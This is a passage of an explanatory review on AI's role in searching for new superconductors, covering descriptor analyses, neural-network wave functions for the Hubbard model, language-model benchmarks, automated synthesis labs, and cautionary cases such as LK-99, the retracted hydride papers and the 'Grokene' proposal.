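Xu and colleagues looked for a property shared by the known high-Tc classes instead of using a model to predict Tc. If cuprates and iron compounds have a simple property in common, an undiscovered class might have it too.

They described each of their 4,253 superconductors with 147 numbers. Of these, 120 are statistics on 20 properties of the material's elements, such as the average and spread of their electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts electrons in a bond). Three more are the density, the volume per atom and how tightly the atoms pack. The last 24 come from neural networks trained to predict stiffness, vibration frequencies and the electron states near the Fermi energy.

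The group then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of the 147 numbers that vary most across materials. The analysis did not use Tc or class names. When the group plotted the materials by the first two combinations, the cuprates and the iron compounds fell in the same fairly small region. Heavy-fermion superconductors, which are also unconventional but have a much lower Tc, fell elsewhere.

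Two descriptors account for most of the pattern. The first is the average deviation of electronegativity, which measures how far the electronegativities of a compound's atoms typically are from their mean. Using standard electronegativities, it is 1.0 for the parent lanthanum cuprate La₂CuO₄ and 0.14 for the conventional superconductor niobium-tin. The highest Tc at a given deviation rises as the deviation grows, and the same trend appears across three subfamilies of iron compounds. The second descriptor is the mean number of valence electrons per atom, and the highest Tc values occur at about 7 to 8.

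The group also trained a gradient-boosting model to predict Tc from all 147 numbers. Its mean absolute error was 3.3 K and its R² was 0.93, but the test materials were a random sample, so these figures do not measure how well it would predict Tc for a new class. Electronegativity deviation was the most important input, and the mean number of valence electrons ranked fourth. Xu and colleagues treat this as complementary evidence for the two descriptors. Both analyses use the same materials, however, which weakens this evidence. Cuprates make up much of the high-Tc data, so any number that separates them from other superconductors will help predict Tc.

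To look for new superconductors, the group searched the Materials Project for compounds in the shared region and ranked them by predicted Tc. The top 20 were mostly relatives of the cuprates or compounds with complicated compositions. The group therefore ran two narrower searches, which gave 43 three-element compounds with flat layers of metal and oxygen, like those in the cuprates, and 53 chlorides that contain an alkali metal and a transition metal. The paper lists these examples:

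| Layered oxide | Predicted Tc | Chloride | Predicted Tc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sr₂TcO₄ | 31.0 K | K₂TaCl₆ | 27.3 K |
| Ca₂MnO₄ | 29.4 K | CsFeCl₆ | 24.6 K |
| Sr₂FeO₄ | 24.3 K | Rb₃Mn₂Cl₇ | 24.0 K |
| Sr₂MnO₄ | 22.0 K | Cs₂CrCl₄ | 23.5 K |
| La₂PdO₄ | 17.1 K | CsTiCl₃ | 17.5 K |

The paper's text also highlights Sr₂CoO₄ and Cs₂TaCl₆, which are not in this list. None of the listed compounds has a predicted Tc above the 39 K of MgB₂. The chlorides are the more interesting group, because the researchers found no earlier report on superconductivity in any of the 53. A chloride that superconducted at even 20 K might be the first of a new class.

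### How much does the shared region show?

The main evidence for the method is that it recovers the nickelates, which were not in the training data. Three nickel compounds that superconduct fall in the region or pass the search. The model predicts a transition temperature of 16.8 K for the neodymium strontium compound, the first nickelate superconductor, close to the measured 9 to 15 K. For La₄Ni₃O₁₀ it predicts 6.8 K, which Xu and colleagues say is within the measured range.

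These matches came after the discoveries, and the nickelates are probably the easiest class to recover. Researchers designed the first ones to imitate the cuprates, so a region drawn around the cuprates is likely to include them. The agreement for La₄Ni₃O₁₀ is also weak evidence, because that compound superconducts under high pressure and the model has no input for pressure.

The known classes also define the region. Xu and colleagues report that it contains 80.5% of the unconventional superconductors above 20 K in their data, but only 21.9% of all the superconductors. They chose the boundaries while looking at those same materials, so the 3.7-fold difference describes how well the boundaries fit and isn't a success rate for new compounds. A better test would use existing data to draw the region around the cuprates alone and check whether the iron compounds fall inside it.

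The two descriptors are also very general. They mostly pick out compounds in which a transition metal gives up electrons to oxygen, fluorine or a similar element, and there are thousands of those. Iron fluoride, FeF₂, satisfies both descriptors, with an electronegativity deviation of 0.96 and an average of 7.3 valence electrons per atom, but it is a magnetic insulator. This does not rule out a link with superconductivity, since undoped cuprates are magnetic insulators too. But Ca₂MnO₄, one of the top candidates, is also a magnetic insulator, and decades of work on doped manganese oxides have not produced a superconductor.

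Xu and colleagues call the region an empirical pattern rather than a criterion for superconductivity, and say that the nickelates do not amount to a test on future discoveries. Their analysis did place two chemically different classes close together without using Tc. It is unknown whether an undiscovered class would also fall in that region, and the heavy-fermion compounds show that unconventional pairing can occur outside it.

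### Neural networks as wave functions

A theory of unconventional pairing could point to compounds that resemble nothing in the data. AI has so far contributed to such a theory most directly through work on the Hubbard model, a simplified grid of electrons that many theorists use to study the cuprates. A neural network represents the model's wave function by taking a list of which sites hold electrons and returning a number for that arrangement. A program samples many arrangements, estimates the total energy and adjusts the network to lower it, which brings the wave function closer to the true ground state. This training uses only the model's equations, so gaps in the databases of superconductors don't affect it.

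The results still depend on how researchers design the network. The disagreement is greatest at the setting most often used for cuprates, which has one hole per eight sites, strong repulsion (U = 8t) and a diagonal hop of −0.2t. *Solving the Hubbard model with Neural Quantum States* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and found stripes. Its wave function combines the states of single electrons, and Roth and colleagues point out that this form cannot represent superconductivity directly.

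*Superconductivity in the t-t' Hubbard Model from Symmetry-Preserving Neural-Network Quantum States* (Rende, Viteritti and Georges, 2026) offers an explanation for the disagreement. On a grid whose edges join up, every site is equivalent, so the ground state should look the same after a sideways shift. A network that isn't required to follow this rule tends to get stuck in one fixed pattern of stripes. In the paper's tests, two random starts led such a network to two different patterns with different energies. Earlier work had found weak superconductivity or none in these patterns.

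Rende and colleagues therefore built the rule into the network. Two runs from random starts then reached the same state, with a lower energy than either striped pattern. On grids of up to 24 by 24 sites with 504 electrons, the correlation between electron pairs levelled off with distance instead of falling to zero, which is the sign of superconductivity. Their estimate of its strength on an infinite grid agrees with an earlier calculation by a different method. Stripes still appeared, but only in the correlations between sites.

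This probably doesn't resolve the question for these settings, although they say it does. Chen and colleagues found superconductivity to be weak or absent at the same settings, and warned that wave functions built from electron pairs, like this one, favour superconductivity. This wave function did match the exact results available for one electron per site, showing no superconductivity there. On a 16 by 16 grid, its energy was only 0.0011t per site below the previous best, equivalent to about 5 K in a cuprate.

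Even a final answer would not by itself provide a new material. These calculations describe the ground state at absolute zero, so they do not give a Tc. People also supplied the ideas, including the model, the rule about shifts and the signs of superconductivity to look for.

One result from Gu and colleagues comes closer to a network finding a concept by itself. In their trained transformer, one part had specialized in hops between neighbouring sites and another in the checkerboard pattern of antiferromagnetism. Nobody had programmed these patterns in, but the researchers recognized them because physicists already knew about both. Another part showed a more complex, spread-out pattern, for which they give no simple interpretation. If a network did contain a new principle of pairing, someone would still have to extract it in a form others could use.

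### Language models and the cuprate literature

Language models might also contribute by combining four decades of results that no single physicist can fully master. *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such models understand those results. Twelve experts on the cuprates wrote 67 questions, and the team collected 1,726 experimental papers, mostly from the reference lists of 15 review articles.

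Six systems answered the questions. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity could search the web, while Google's NotebookLM and a system the team built relied on the collected papers. Experts scored each answer 0 (bad), 1 (acceptable) or 2 (good) for balance, completeness, brevity and use of evidence, without knowing which system had written it. NotebookLM had the highest average score on all four, though its lead on brevity was slight. The team's own system was weaker on text but found more relevant figures than Perplexity, the only other system that regularly supplied images.

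All six systems answered well when a question had a definite numerical answer, but did worse when they had to connect different kinds of experiment. For one question, the experts listed ten lines of evidence for a quantum critical point (a change in the ground state at a particular doping). The best answers covered only a few. The systems missed relevant papers that did not use the term "quantum critical point", even when those papers were in the collection. They also cited early evidence about pairing in some cuprates without mentioning later work that had revised it, and they could not interpret data in graphs.

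The answers date from December 2024, so they show little about the models of late 2026. A newer test, *CMT-Benchmark* (2025), contains 50 research-level problems in the theory of solids, with answers that a program can check. GPT-5 solved 30% of them, the 17 models tested averaged 11%, and 18 problems went unsolved. The strongest 2026 models appear to have no published scores on either test. Given how fast AI models have improved in mathematics, the 2026 models would probably do much better on *CMT-Benchmark*, where each problem has one correct answer.

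In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) used language models to map the disagreement about what makes electrons pair. They started with about 180,000 papers on superconductivity and kept the most-cited tenth from each year. A model then scored each paper from 0 to 5 on how strongly it supported each of nine pairing mechanisms. About 5,400 papers supported at least one mechanism, and these supported 1.8 on average. Magnetic fluctuations, lattice vibrations and direct electron repulsion had the most support.

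The map matches what specialists already believe, which suggests the method works, but support in the literature is not evidence that a mechanism is correct. Choosing papers by citations also favours popular ideas. If the right explanation is in a paper few people have cited, this method would have discarded it at the first step.

### Would success in mathematics carry over?

Optimists point to AI's progress in mathematics in 2026. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 problems. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). AI has already helped the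 theory of superconductivity a little, since Rens used language models to help prove the upper limit on Tc in the Eliashberg equations.

Sceptics doubt the comparison because that proof had a definite target, an inequality that was already known, and a computer could check the core of the argument. A theory of pairing in the cuprates has to agree with measurements that physicists can interpret in different ways, as the two recent experiments on the pseudogap show. Explaining unconventional superconductivity is therefore mostly an open-ended task. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026), which is about AI in general, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

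The discovery of a new superconductor, however, is easier to verify than a theory of how it works, because careful measurements can usually settle whether a sample superconducts. A discovery also doesn't have to wait for a theory, as the cuprates and the iron-based superconductors show. The sceptics' argument is therefore stronger against an AI-made theory of pairing than against an AI-guided discovery of a new class. The obstacle to such a discovery is that researchers must synthesise and measure each candidate, whereas a computer can check thousands of proofs in a day.

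Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led work on materials discovery at Google DeepMind, was cautious in 2024 about whether AI would soon produce a breakthrough material. His main concern was that machine learning works best on materials like those in its training data, while discovery requires going beyond them. He has since changed his mind, and in 2025 he co-founded Periodic Labs, which is looking for better superconductors.

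In a later interview with Latitude Media, he gave several reasons for his new confidence. OpenAI's o1 had shown that a model can get better answers by using more computing time on a problem, so models could improve without more training data. Language models had also become much better at mathematics, coding and using software tools, and laboratory robots had become cheaper and more capable. A model could now propose an experiment, read the result and adjust the next one.

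Cubuk still thinks it would be difficult to "just reason your way into a much better superconductor", and guesses that some undiscovered law limits how well anyone can predict outside the training data. He also said that AI was not yet better than people at proposing hypotheses. His confidence rests on making many well-chosen attempts, most of which will fail. He has a financial interest in this view, but it fits the held-out tests better than the claim that models can now predict new classes. The interview predates the mathematical results of 2026, so he could not have taken them into account.

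Meredig and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2018. They cite an experiment by some of the same researchers in which a model began with a few randomly chosen superconductors. At each step it picked the material whose Tc it was least certain about, was given its recorded Tc and updated its predictions. It consistently reached the cuprates in fewer steps than an unguided search, even though a model with no cuprates in its training data predicts a low Tc for them. However, every material it could pick was a superconductor, while most materials in a real search would not be.

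The list also already contained the cuprates. This is less unfair than it seems, because a new class could be among compounds that chemists have made but never cooled to test for superconductivity. MgB₂, for example, was known long before anyone found that it superconducts. A ranking by predicted Tc would probably put the first member of a new class far down the list, as it did with the iron compounds, but a ranking by uncertainty might not.

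## What would it take to make a candidate and prove that it superconducts?

Even with a good ranking of candidates, someone has to make the compounds and show that they superconduct. Researchers have made well-publicized mistakes at both steps, and AI can make some of those mistakes easier to repeat.

### Why a computed structure is not a recipe

A DFT calculation gives the positions of the atoms at absolute zero and the compound's energy relative to competing phases. To make the compound, a chemist also needs to know which powders to mix, how hot to heat them, for how long and in what gas. These choices matter because the powders rarely turn into the target in one step. Usually two react first, and their product then reacts with a third. If that first product is almost as stable as the target, little energy is left to drive the last step, and the reaction stalls.

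*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes two routes to a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉. In the first, the powders form two simpler phosphates, and turning those into the target releases only 0.008 eV per atom. In the second, a different intermediate forms, and the last step releases 0.077 eV per atom. The second route raised the yield by about 70%.

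Metastable compounds are harder to make because the heat that lets atoms move also lets them rearrange into a more stable mixture. The chemist needs a route that forms the target without letting it turn into that mixture. The Stanford group made the first nickelate superconductor this way, by removing oxygen from a film that had already formed.

Some elements evaporate before they react. Mercury boils at 357 °C, but the superconductor Hg-1223 forms at roughly 800 to 900 °C, so chemists seal the ingredients in a quartz tube, where the toxic vapour builds up pressure. A robot that handles powders in open air can't carry out this synthesis.

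The last obstacle is doping. Calculations usually assume a formula with whole numbers, but many materials superconduct only when their composition differs slightly from that formula. Iron selenide with 1% extra iron superconducts at about 8 K, but with 3% extra it doesn't superconduct. The undoped parents of the lanthanum cuprates and of the first iron arsenides don't superconduct at ambient pressure either. A laboratory that tested only the undoped parent of a new class of superconductors could therefore record a failure, even if the sample was perfect.

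### The A-Lab

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is the best-known attempt to automate this work. Its targets, taken from databases of calculated compounds, were all stable or within 0.01 eV per atom of the hull, and none was expected to react with air. For each target, a language model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes based on those for similar compounds, and a second model chose the temperature. Robot arms mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces, ground up the product and took an X-ray pattern, which two more models interpreted. If the target made up less than half of the product, an algorithm planned another recipe that avoided the intermediates at which earlier reactions had stopped.

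The original version of the 2023 paper *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Critics usually give the number as 43, probably because they include two more that the researchers made by regrinding and reheating samples by hand.

Leeman, Schoop, Palgrave and colleagues disputed the claim. According to Inácio's summary of their critique, about two-thirds of the 43 compounds were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew, and "no new materials have been discovered". An ordered crystal and its disordered version can give very similar X-ray patterns, so software set up to identify the ordered one can easily misidentify the disordered one.

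In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature* on 19 January 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledge that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science, and they remove the word from the paper's title. They also re-examined the X-ray patterns by hand. They excluded one compound that had been in the training data, which left 40 successes from 57 targets. Four of the 40 are now classed as inconclusive, leaving 36 confirmed.

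The correction doesn't fully answer the critics. The A-Lab group counts a target as made if either an ordered or a partly disordered version forms, whereas the critics count a disordered version as a known compound. The same sample can therefore be a successful synthesis to the A-Lab group but not a discovery to the critics. This matters in a search for superconductors because the predicted Tc is for the ordered version.

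Only 30% of the 353 recipes the A-Lab tried produced their target. Of the 17 targets that never formed, 11 involved reactions that were too slow. One lost an ingredient to evaporation, and another melted and cooled into a glass. Three were probably less stable than calculated. One of these, a lanthanum manganese oxide, seemed stable only because DFT gave too high an energy for a competing compound that chemists make routinely.

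The A-Lab's task was also easier than making most proposed superconductors. The guided-diffusion search at the University of Florida accepted compounds up to 0.2 eV per atom above the hull, 20 times the A-Lab's limit. The A-Lab also only had to identify what it had made, not measure any useful property.

### Laboratories built to find superconductors

Periodic Labs is making the most direct attempt to automate the search for superconductors. Ekin Dogus Cubuk founded the company in 2025 with Liam Fedus, a co-creator of ChatGPT, and it raised $300 million in its first funding round (SiliconANGLE, *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI*, 2025). *Periodic Labs* (Maini, 2026), a profile published by a venture capital firm's research arm, calls a high-temperature superconductor the company's "north star". The company plans to have a model read the literature, run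 simulations and choose what to make. The measured results would then serve as the reward signal in the model's training, in place of the human ratings that helped train ChatGPT.

Periodic's laboratory in Menlo Park, California, is running. 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company released its first model, Neon, which has about a trillion parameters and interprets X-ray patterns. Periodic says that Neon outscored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Periodic's own benchmark. The A-Lab dispute arose from the interpretation of X-ray patterns, so a better model for that step would help. But when two structures fit a pattern equally well, choosing between them takes a different measurement, not a better model.

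Fedus says published papers leave out too many details to train an AI on them. A sentence such as "we synthesized this material" can hide a huge number of choices. Periodic therefore records the hypothesis, procedure and result of each experiment. It first had its scientists wear cameras, which they disliked, then switched to voice notes and uploaded notebooks. Even a small laboratory soon produced more data than its staff could interpret.

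Periodic appears not to have published a new superconductor as of December 2026. According to Maini, its early customers are in the semiconductor industry. Sales to them could fund a long search for superconductors, but could also lead the company to focus on other materials.

Google DeepMind has a similar plan. In December 2025, Hassabis, Ibrahim and colleagues announced in *Strengthening our partnership with the UK government to support prosperity and security* that an automated materials laboratory would open in the UK in 2026 and make and test hundreds of materials a day. The laboratory's targets include superconductors, according to Fortune (2025). Artem Mishchenko, a specialist in materials made of atom-thin layers, has led its creation since November 2025, according to the University of Manchester's *Prof. Artem Mischenko*. Google DeepMind's undated job advertisement *Materials Laboratory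 Scientist, Thin Films, DeepMind* describes the laboratory as still being set up. As of December 2026, DeepMind does not appear to have announced that the laboratory has opened or that it has made a superconductor.

SuperC, the consortium behind the two kagome borides, has set the most explicit deadline for finding a room-temperature superconductor: 2033. Aalto University says the process that led to the borides could yield thousands more superconductors, but these would not bring the target closer if they also superconduct only below 1 K.

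### How much could a fast laboratory cover?

Suppose a laboratory makes and tests 300 samples a day, which is one reading of DeepMind's "hundreds", and runs every day of the year. The A-Lab needed about six recipes per target. If the material also has to be doped, the laboratory might try ten compositions of each target. The table applies these assumptions to four lists of candidates. The last two come from GNoME, a DeepMind project led by Cubuk that predicted 2.2 million crystal structures in 2023 and identified 380,000 of them as stable.

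| Candidates | One sample each | Six recipes each | Six recipes, ten compositions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 741 from the BEE-NET search | 2.5 days | 15 days | 5 months |
| 68,000 from ElementsClaw | 7.5 months | 3.7 years | 37 years |
| 380,000 stable GNoME structures | 3.5 years | 21 years | 210 years |
| All 2.2 million GNoME structures | 20 years | 120 years | 1,200 years |

A laboratory that started in January 2027 could make about 770,000 samples by the end of 2033. If it tried six recipes for each structure, it would cover a third of GNoME's 380,000 stable structures, or only 3% if it also tried ten compositions of each. The A-Lab worked much more slowly, at just over three targets a day. At that rate, the 380,000 structures would take about 310 years.

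These lists are also a small part of what chemists could try. Hg-1223 contains five elements, and 80 usable elements give about 24 million combinations of five. Making one sample of each combination, with only one ratio of its elements, would take 220 years at 300 samples a day.

Thin films could improve these numbers considerably. DeepMind's advertisement mentions screening thousands of compositions on a single wafer, where the proportions of the elements vary from one side to the other. One wafer could then cover all ten compositions and many more. But a film can behave differently from a bulk crystal of the same compound, as happens with the nickelates.

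A laboratory that tested samples only at room temperature could check each one in seconds, but it would have missed the first member of every known class of superconductors, including the first cuprate, which superconducts only below about 35 K. To find a new class, a laboratory has to cool its samples, preferably to a few kelvin. The quick magnetic test in the guided-diffusion work took about ten minutes per sample, so 300 samples would need about 50 hours of instrument time, or about 17 hours on each of three instruments.

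Speed therefore helps most when the list of candidates is short and well chosen. Generative models don't yet provide such a list for unconventional superconductors. Inácio searched 1,248 structures from MatterGen, Microsoft's generative model, for any that were new and stable and had a structural feature associated with known pairing mechanisms, and found none. The structural condition could also reject a class of superconductors with an unfamiliar mechanism, so this result is stronger evidence about the supply of cuprate-like and iron-like candidates than about the chance of finding something new.

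### What counts as proof

Once a sample exists, no single measurement proves that it superconducts, because something else can imitate each sign.

| Evidence | What a superconductor should show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero resistance | No measurable voltage while a current flows | A lost contact, a thin thread of impurity, or a steep drop in an ordinary conductor |
| Field expulsion | The sample pushes out a magnetic field as it cools | Ordinary diamagnetism, magnetic impurities, or a badly subtracted background |
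| Heat-capacity jump | A sudden rise on cooling through Tc | A structural or magnetic transition |
| Bulk fraction | Most of the volume expels the field | A thin superconducting shell that shields the interior |
| Reproduction | Other laboratories get the same result from their own samples | The same recipe can produce the same impurity |

Resistance is the easiest property to measure, but also the easiest to misread. If a thread of superconducting impurity connects the contacts, the whole sample appears to have no resistance. A thousandfold drop in an ordinary material's resistance also looks like a drop to zero on a linear scale, so researchers need to use a logarithmic scale or state an upper limit on the resistance. In a superconductor, a magnetic field or a larger current should lower the transition temperature.

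To test whether a sample expels a magnetic field (the Meissner effect), researchers cool it twice, first with the field off, applying it afterwards, and then with the field already on. Only the second run tests for the effect, because any perfect conductor would keep out a field applied after cooling. The superconducting fraction can look too high in the first run, because a thin superconducting shell can shield the whole interior, and it looks too low in the second because defects trap some of the field.

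Floating above a magnet does little to prove that a material superconducts. Pyrolytic graphite, which is not a superconductor, also floats at room temperature, even though its magnetic response is about 2,000 times weaker than that of a material that fully expels a magnetic field.

A recent, unsettled claim also involves graphite. In *Signs of Possible High-Temperature Superconductivity in Graphite Intercalated with Lithium-Based Alloys*, Ksenofontov, Minkov and colleagues (2025) inserted metals between graphite's layers and found transitions between 240 and 350 K at ambient pressure. They belong to the Mainz group that discovered superconductivity in H₃S, and they measured magnetic moment, trapped field and resistance. But the superconducting fraction was below 0.1%, and even 0.1% would give a magnetic response only about twice as strong as graphite's own. The group favours small superconducting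 regions as the explanation but says the graphite's ordinary magnetism might be an alternative. Until someone isolates those regions or makes more of them, nobody can say which compound, if any, is superconducting.

A heat-capacity jump is the hardest sign of superconductivity for a trace impurity to produce, because every part of the sample contributes in proportion to its amount. But the jump is hard to see at high temperatures. In basic BCS theory, it is 1.43 times the electrons' normal heat capacity at Tc. For a typical metal at 295 K, the jump would be about 0.4 joules per kelvin for each mole of atoms, while the lattice contributes up to 25, so the jump would be less than 2% of the total. In the kagome borides, near 1 K, the lattice contributes almost nothing and the jump is easy to see.

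### LK-99

In July 2023, Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and colleagues in Seoul claimed that LK-99 superconducts at ambient pressure up to about 400 K. LK-99 is a lead phosphate in which copper replaces some of the lead. Their evidence included a steep fall in resistance near 105 °C and a video of a fragment tilting up above a magnet with one edge still touching it.

Within about ten days, several theorists had posted DFT calculations. Sinéad Griffin of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found flat bands at the Fermi energy, which can favour superconductivity. This was far from confirmation, though many people online took it as such. The calculation gave no Tc, and it assumed the proposed crystal structure, with copper on one lead site, although copper has a lower energy on another. DFT is also unreliable for a partly filled flat band, because the repulsion between electrons can turn such a material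 into an insulator.

Copper sulphide, a by-product of the LK-99 recipe, changes its crystal structure at about 104 °C. Prashant Jain, a chemist at the University of Illinois, recognized this as the temperature at which LK-99's resistance had reportedly dropped. A group in Beijing then measured copper sulphide itself and found that its resistance falls more than a thousandfold at the transition. Researchers at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart found that LK-99 crystals grown without sulphur were insulators, with a resistance of millions of ohms. Other groups found that ordinary ferromagnetism could explain why fragments of LK-99 tilted over a magnet. By mid-August, it was largely settled that LK-99 was not a room-temperature superconductor.

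Some laboratories that tried to repeat the work saw the same fall in resistance because they followed the same recipe and made the same impurity. A reproduction is therefore more convincing when the second group makes the compound in a different way.

The calculations could not have exposed the error because they assumed the claimed structure. A machine-learning model that predicts Tc from a structure has the same limitation. It can estimate how a crystal would behave if it existed, but it can't determine what a lab has actually made. AI also speeds up supporting calculations much more than it speeds up growing a clean crystal, so the next false claim could attract far more apparent support before anyone tests it.

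### The retracted hydride papers

The problem with the claims of Ranga Dias, a physicist then at the University of Rochester, was the data. Dias and colleagues reported two room-temperature superconductors in *Nature*. The first, in 2020, was a compound of carbon, sulphur and hydrogen with a Tc of 288 K at 267 GPa. The second, in 2023, was a lutetium hydride containing nitrogen, with a Tc of 294 K at only 1 GPa. *Nature* retracted the papers in September 2022 and November 2023, and *Physical Review Letters* retracted a third, on manganese sulphide, in 2023. An investigation for the university concluded in 2024 that Dias had committed research misconduct, including fabricating data. He has denied wrongdoing.

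Both *Nature* papers presented the expected kinds of evidence, including falls in resistance and a magnetic response, and both passed peer review. The dispute over the first centred on how the group had processed its magnetic data. A diamond anvil cell produces a much larger magnetic signal than the sample inside it, so researchers have to subtract a background. *Nature*'s editors found that the group had used a non-standard procedure to do this, which the paper did not describe. When the underlying data became available, Jorge Hirsch and Dirk van der Marel showed that part of the published curve could be split into a smooth line and a series of equal steps, a pattern that measurement noise would not produce.

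Eight of the lutetium paper's eleven authors asked for its retraction. By then, a group in Nanjing had made a similar compound and found no superconductivity. A team that included Christoph Heil and Lilia Boeri also used machine-learned potentials to explore more than 200,000 structures of lutetium, nitrogen and hydrogen, and found none with a Tc anywhere near room temperature. This was a much better use of calculation than in the LK-99 case, because the team searched for any structure that could explain the claim instead of assuming the proposed one. The search could not rule out unconventional pairing, but it gave physicists a good reason to doubt the measurement.

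Other researchers can't verify an AI-assisted claim from a graph and a list of tests alone. They also need the raw readings and the code that turned them into the graph. An automated laboratory could routinely save every reading as the instrument produces it. Retracted results can also end up in training data, because a program that extracts critical temperatures from papers will collect them unless someone filters them out. There are so few measurements near room temperature that even two false ones could distort a model's predictions there.

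### Grokene

Grokene, a sheet of graphene with a regular pattern of potassium-like atoms, exists only as a calculation. The DEARDAO DeSci Collaborative Team and Ding selected it using a version of Grok-3, xAI's language model. Their paper, *AI-Guided Computational Design of a Room-Temperature, Ambient-Pressure Superconductor Candidate* (2026), reports λ = 3.8 and ω_log = 1,650 K, which give a Tc of 325 K in the Allen-Dynes formula.

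By the team's own calculation, a single layer would not superconduct at room temperature. The superfluid stiffness is low in such a thin sheet, so heat would scramble the phases of the electron pairs at about 120 K. The inputs listed in the paper give about 94 K instead, which is within the stated uncertainty. The team suggests stacking layers to raise this temperature and makes a preliminary estimate of 180 to 200 K for two layers.

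The 325 K figure is also doubtful. Elsewhere, the paper reports an effective phonon energy, weighted by coupling, of about 80 meV, or 930 K. The logarithmic average should be no higher than that, and with ω_log = 930 K the formula gives about 183 K.

Two other results for Grokene don't fit the claimed coupling. At λ = 3.8, solving the Eliashberg equations should give a much higher Tc than the plain formula, as it did for Li₂AgH₆, but the team reports a fall from 325 to 310 K. The team also puts the ratio of twice the gap to Tc at 3.4, slightly below the basic BCS value. Strong coupling should raise this ratio well above the BCS value. In lead, where λ is about 1.5, the ratio is about 4.4.

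The combination claimed for Grokene would be extraordinary even if the numbers were consistent. Gao and colleagues found no metal that came close to combining an ω_log of 1,800 K with a λ of 2, and Grokene would have nearly twice that λ at almost the same ω_log.

The paper has many features that normally inspire confidence, including error bars, convergence tests, public code and a Solana blockchain record of its files. A blockchain record can show that nobody has altered a file since its upload, but not that the calculation is correct. AI tools can now easily produce all of this, so these features are weaker evidence of care than they used to be. Checking whether a paper's numbers agree with one another takes a few minutes and should come before any attempt at synthesis.

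The team proposes to make Grokene by exposing graphene to alkali-metal vapour in a vacuum, but nobody has reported doing so. The most similar measured material the team cites, two sheets of graphene with calcium between them, superconducts at about 5.7 K.
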